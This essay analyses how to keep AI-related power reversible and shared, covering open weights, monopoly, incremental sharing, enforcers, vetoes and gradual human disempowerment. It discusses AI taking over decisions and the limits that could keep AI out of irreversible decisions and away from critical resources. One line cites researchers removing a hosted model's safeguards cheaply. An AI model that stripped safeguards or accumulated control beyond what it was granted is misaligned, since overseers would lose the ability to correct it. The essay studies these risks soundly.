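| Shared | Paid access to an AI model that a company hosts | An AI model that anyone can download |
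| Exclusive | A secret state AI project | Self-replicating probes on their way to other stars |

Only the probes are currently a winner-take-all decision. A government can cancel its secret project, and rivals that discover the project might be able to sabotage it, at least until it produces a decisive advantage. Paid access looks safest because it benefits many people and the company can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. But the company can also cut off a customer it dislikes, and a government can order it to withdraw a model, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. Often only one party can reverse a decision, so keeping AI both recallable and shared requires sharing the power to recall it.

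### What a developer gives up by publishing a model

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone can copy and run it. A company that hosts a model can watch how customers use it, limit their access, update its safeguards and switch it off. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, the developer loses all these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on without the developer knowing.

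Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, so they have little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. Because users can easily undo a model's safety training, Tse and colleagues recommend also leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Undoing the safety training then won't recover that knowledge, though users can still supply it later.

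On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives warned American companies against relying on Chinese open models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they said that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. They compared this to replacing telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, for which Congress funded a $5 billion programme. In their foreword to a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen say that replacing AI models "can take months of work", but that tracing them is far harder than finding a piece of equipment, because people adapt and rename the copies. A company can therefore still reverse its decision to use an open model, even though the model's publication is irreversible.

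Attackers use these models too. On 24 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency says hacking tools, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", have made attacks cheaper. These resellers illegally sell access to hosted models, so hosting a model doesn't keep every attacker out, but a company can close a reseller's account, whereas it can't reach a copy on an attacker's own computer.

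The agency found that the attackers were exploiting only known kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. So far, defenders can mostly manage the harm. But security updates couldn't stop a new plague if a future open model helped someone design one.

### Copies that nobody can confiscate

The permanence of open weights also protects against monopoly. If a handful of companies host all the powerful AI, those companies, or a government that controls them, can decide who may use it and for what. A determined leader might weaken the institutions that most safeguards against a coup depend on, but would find it much harder to take away millions of copies of a model on other people's computers.

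*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) gives the example of a dissident who needs help planning a protest overnight. If she asks a hosted model, the company hosting it can read her questions, and her government may be able to obtain them. With an open model on her own laptop, she can work in private. Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI, admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants they need.

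*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train a leading model, but they can download a smaller open model and adapt it to their own languages and laws. Gomes expects that if rich countries restrict open models without offering an alternative, users will become more dependent on foreign companies or turn to suppliers that nobody monitors.

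Open models also make it harder for a company to abuse its position in the market. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) says that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of hosted models in working products. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models, but the concern about concentration is reasonable because customers with no alternative have to accept a provider's terms. Open weights also let outside researchers look for hidden loyalties in a model without asking the developer's permission.

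This gives less protection the further open models lag behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap at less than a year, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about four months in September. A four-month lead matters fairly little if AI capability doubles every year, but it would make the leader 16 times as capable if capability doubled every month. The leader may also have a better model that it hasn't released.

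A model is of limited use without chips to run it on. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common difficulty with open models was the cost of computing. Open weights therefore seem to be a good defence against a company that wants to control ordinary uses of AI, but a much weaker one against an actor with far more chips and a secret system.

### The incentive to stop sharing

Companies that are behind have good reasons to share, because sharing wins them users and a reputation and weakens the leader's hold on the market. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that Chinese openness could deprive American companies of their global user base and their ability to set technical standards.

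But a company that catches up has less to gain from giving its work away. The House chairmen say that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A promise to publish the next model is easy to withdraw. Users could keep the open models they already have, but those copies would gradually fall behind.

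One way to prevent this would be to share AI progress in small steps. Everyone would first get an AI assistant well short of superintelligence. Developers would then make a small improvement and give it to everyone before they started building the next. Any developer that kept an improvement to itself would have a system only slightly better than everyone else's.

A rough model shows how small the steps would have to be. Suppose an actor's power is its share of the world's chips multiplied by the quality of its AI. A developer with 20% of the chips would need AI more than four times as good as everyone else's to overpower them together. If each step made AI 1.5 times as good, the developer could keep three improvements to itself and still be weaker (1.5³ ≈ 3.4), but a fourth would put it ahead (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), so the others would have to notice before then. If actors with only half of the remaining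 chips were willing to resist, the second hidden improvement would be enough.

An actor with more than half the chips could overpower everyone else even if they all had the same AI. By Gomes's figures, the United States as a whole already has more than half, although rival companies own most of its chips. Small steps would therefore restrain a company more than they would restrain a government that could take over all the companies in its country.

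Sharing every step with everyone would also help people who want to cause harm. If a billion people had an assistant that could help kill millions, and one in ten million wanted to use it that way, that would be about a hundred people. Developers could look for dangerous uses before each release and help others prepare for them. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did something like this with its model GLM-5.3. It let selected security partners test the model first, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations.

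This order takes advantage of the fact that a company can open a closed model later. Some risk remains, and Tse and colleagues warn that small risks add up over successive releases. If each of 20 releases had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%.

The hardest part is making sure nobody starts the next step early. Countries would need ways to monitor data centres and shut down projects that broke the rules, much as they would for a complete pause.

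### Who stops the enforcer?

A body strong enough to stop every bid for dominance might be dominant itself. A world police force that could disarm any country would come close to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Whoever captured that force would gain a decisive advantage without having to build one.

Even a small risk of capture matters if the enforcer is supposed to last. If a faction has a 1% chance of taking it over each year, the chance of at least one takeover in fifty years is about 40%. Countries might recover from a takeover if the enforcer were weak, but perhaps not if no combination of them could defeat it.

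The alternative is for several powers to enforce the rule against one another. Suppose there are five equal powers and one tries to dominate. If each of the other four has an independent 70% chance of joining the resistance, the chance that enough of them join is:

| Powers needed to stop the attempt | Chance that enough join |
|---|---|
| Two | 92% |
| Three | 65% |
| All four | 24% |

Mutual enforcement works best when a few powers can stop an attempt at domination without the others, but it works badly if one power has grown so strong that all the others must join. Each country would also prefer to leave the resisting to others, and the offender can buy some of them off. Several enforcers might instead agree to divide the world among themselves, which would still be domination for everyone else.

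A single enforcer can act faster than several powers and doesn't have to persuade anyone. That would be a large advantage if a few hours' delay could be decisive. If there are months or years to act, slow action by several powers seems safer, because a mistake or betrayal by one of them would not immediately decide the future.

Some designs combine central oversight with shared control. Gomes proposes an institution for AI with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but has no army. Such a body could detect violations and leave countries to respond, or it could have the power to switch off chips but no large supply of them for its own use. The chips would stay spread among many countries, like the nuclear plants in the 1946 plan by Oppenheimer and his colleagues.

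These designs would limit what the enforcer could do after a takeover, but they wouldn't make it harmless. An agency that could switch off every country's chips could exempt one country and so dominate the rest. It would be safer to require several powers to approve each shutdown and to let each of them inspect the chips that stayed on.

### Changes that nobody decides to make

An enforcer that can act only after someone makes a forbidden decision may never have grounds to act. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their civilisation through ordinary, incremental progress in AI. Companies might replace workers and then managers with AI. AI might produce more and more of the culture that shapes what people believe. Governments might depend less on citizens, and so have less reason to do what citizens want. Each step could be reversible and open to everyone, yet still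 leave people with less influence.

Competition could shift important decisions from people to AI even if nobody liked the result. Suppose two groups of companies start out with equal output. The first keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the second leaves those decisions to AI and grows by 10%. The first group's share of their combined output would fall from 50% to 28% after twenty years, and to 9% after fifty.

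Losing influence isn't necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A town that lets AI run its water supply can take over again if its engineers still know how to run it. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how such options could disappear as people lose the skills they would need and essential services become so dependent on AI that removing it would risk a collapse.

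Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say in politics may organise against AI well before it replaces them. Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, and that these reactions could redirect or even reverse its spread.

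The Alignment Forum essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that slow change gives people time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with help from AI. It also suggests that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because such AI might make much better decisions than people do. A government might reasonably leave many decisions to AI for that reason. But a government that gave up the ability to take those decisions back would have no remedy if the AI turned out to be less well aligned than it seemed.

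The argument about time is convincing as long as people can still resist effectively. Workers whose labor isn't needed can't put much pressure on an employer by striking. *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people may not notice cultural disempowerment, since culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. This is possible but very hard to test, because a contented population could be either free or manipulated.

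Gradual disempowerment could leave no person or group in charge, which would not be a winner-take-all outcome. But it could also give one company or ruler control of most of the AI that everyone depended on. A ban on seizing power would not cover this if every contract and purchase along the way was legal.

### A theorem about irreversible decisions

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, try to describe this gradual shift mathematically. They measure a decision-maker's control by multiplying four numbers:

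control = λ × ι × ρ × φ

Here λ is how often it makes decisions, ι is their average impact, ρ is the number of places where each takes effect, and φ is the fraction of decisions that take effect and that no one outside can reverse in practice.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with an impact of 1 in each of ten places, and people can reverse 99% of them. Its control is 1,000 × 1 × 10 × 0.01 = 100. A company's board makes two decisions a day with an average impact of 250, each in one place, and nobody outside can reverse them, so the board's control is 500. If the company gets busy and people can reverse only 90% of the AI's decisions, the AI's control rises to 1,000. By this measure, the AI then has more control than the board, although the AI's abilities haven't changed.

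Shu and Wei also show how small risks accumulate. If each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, a million actions have a 63% chance of causing at least one. A low error rate per action can therefore be misleading when AI acts very often.

Their main theorem states that human institutions will stay in control if three conditions hold at all times:

- AI has no authority over irreversible decisions.
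- AI has no direct control over critical resources, such as weapons, energy systems and large computing clusters.
- AI can increase its own abilities and permissions no faster than a limit that people outside the system set and review.

These limits are sensible, and they don't require anyone to prove that an AI will always behave well. But the theorem establishes much less than it appears to, because its conclusion is close to an assumption. The proof covers only the decisions that matter most for control, and the first two conditions already keep AI from making those decisions alone.

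The proof also doesn't show that the AI's total control must stay below the people's. In the example, people could approve ten times as many chips for the AI. The AI might then make 10,000 small decisions a day and overtake the board in total control without making any irreversible decision itself. The third condition limits how fast the AI expands but not how far, so an allowance of one unit a year permits a hundred units in a century.

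The words "at all times" are the most demanding part. Shu and Wei explain why such limits tend to erode. An organisation first lets AI make recommendations, then carry out low-risk tasks, then handle exceptions. Each step saves money, and staff cuts make it harder to go back. A decision that was reversible when the organisation made it can therefore become irreversible later, after the check on irreversible decisions is over.

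The theorem also compares only AI with people, so a dictator who personally approved every irreversible decision, controlled all the weapons and reviewed every upgrade to the AI could satisfy all three conditions. Preventing winner-take-all outcomes would require similar limits on human leaders, which brings back the problem of who would enforce those limits.

### What could set off a response?

Gradual change has no obvious moment of decision, so a rule might take effect when a measurement such as market share, the level of automation or computing power crosses a limit.

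Market share is a familiar measure from competition law, but the AI industry can look concentrated or highly competitive depending on which market people measure. According to the World Economic Forum article, three providers account for 88% of American companies' use of hosted models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Mozilla found that eight of the ten models handling the most text in August had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. A company that kept its best AI for itself would have no market share for that model.

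A limit on automation would more directly address Kulveit and colleagues' concern. Shu and Wei suggest measuring how many actions AI initiates and how often people override them. For example, a government could require a public review when AI started more than half of an agency's decisions. But an organisation could get around the limit by paying someone to click "approve". A person who approves 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds per decision, which is rarely enough for a real review.

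*Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens whose work they no longer need. Governments could also watch for a fall in the share of their revenue that comes from wages, which might be a useful warning. A tax on AI wouldn't solve the problem alone, though, since it could make a government even more dependent on AI companies for its income.

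Computing power is easier to measure, and regulators already use it as a trigger. Under the European Union's AI Act, they presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computing power, so the most dangerous changes fall far below any such limit. In one experiment Gomes cites, researchers removed the safeguards from a hosted OpenAI model using ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

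Computing power seems a better guide to who could dominate than to what a particular model can do. For instance, a country might agree to outside inspections if one company or agency came to control 30% of its AI chips. The owner could split the chips among friendly companies, so inspectors would also need to know who controls those companies. Any single measurement is open to this sort of evasion, so it would be safer to use several and to let each one trigger an investigation instead of an automatic penalty.

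### Vetoes in an emergency

An investigation is of little use if one country can block the response. Shared control usually gives several people or countries a veto, which protects them from a rash decision but can also leave them unable to act. If ten countries each independently have a 90% chance of approving a justified action, the chance that all ten approve it is only 35%. If seven votes are enough, the chance of approval is about 99%.

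In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a veto meant to protect the nobles from a powerful king helped foreign powers dominate the country. From the seventeenth century, a single member of parliament could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Russia and Prussia paid members to use the veto, which kept the country from reforming its taxes and army. A new constitution abolished the veto in 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

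Making it easy to stop an AI project and hard to start one avoids some of these conflicts, but not when inaction would be irreversible. If a rogue state were about to launch self-replicating probes, a veto on intercepting them would let it succeed. A country gaining from gradual change could also veto every response until the others were too weak to object.

The parties could agree that a veto only delays urgent action, as it did for some decisions in the early years of Intelsat. Or they could let a smaller group act at once if its action was reversible and ended after 30 days unless the others approved it. This rule would allow the group to seize a suspect data centre, which it could later give back, but not to destroy it.

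Much would then depend on how an emergency is defined, and a government that wants more power can usually find an emergency to justify it. The group that declares an emergency should therefore not gain from it. That is easy to arrange for a dispute over one data centre, but much harder when every major power has an interest in the result.

### Can a rule against permanence be permanent?

A rule against permanent decisions seems to defeat itself. If people can repeal it, someone who wants to dominate the world can start by trying to repeal it. If no one can repeal it, the rule is itself a permanent decision that binds people who never agreed to it.

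A rule that reliably prevented dictatorship would lock in one feature of the future under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in, because it would make many possible futures much less likely. But it would leave open what people value, how they govern themselves and what they do with the stars. A permanent dictatorship could settle all of those questions. People who object to permanence because it removes choices can therefore accept a small loss of choice to prevent a much larger one without contradicting themselves.

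The rule doesn't have to last forever either, as long as it is hard for one faction to repeal quickly. Suppose repeal requires a large majority in each of three votes held ten years apart. A faction with an independent 30% chance of winning each vote would succeed about 3% of the time, while a widely supported reform with a 90% chance each time would succeed about 73% of the time. Later generations could still correct a mistake, though they might have to wait twenty years. That delay would do serious harm if the rule was blocking a medical treatment, but little if it only stopped countries from claiming other galaxies.

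Germany's 1949 constitution protects some principles from amendment but gives the public a lawful way to replace the whole document. Article 79 forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, so a temporary majority in parliament can't legally remove them that way. Under Article 146, the constitution will lapse when a new one, freely adopted by the German people, takes effect. Lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution could drop the protected principles.

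A global rule against domination could have a similar exit that only a free decision by people in many countries could trigger. Somebody would have to judge whether the decision was free, which would be difficult if AI could change what voters wanted or falsify the count. The exit would also be useless if one actor were already strong enough to ignore the result.
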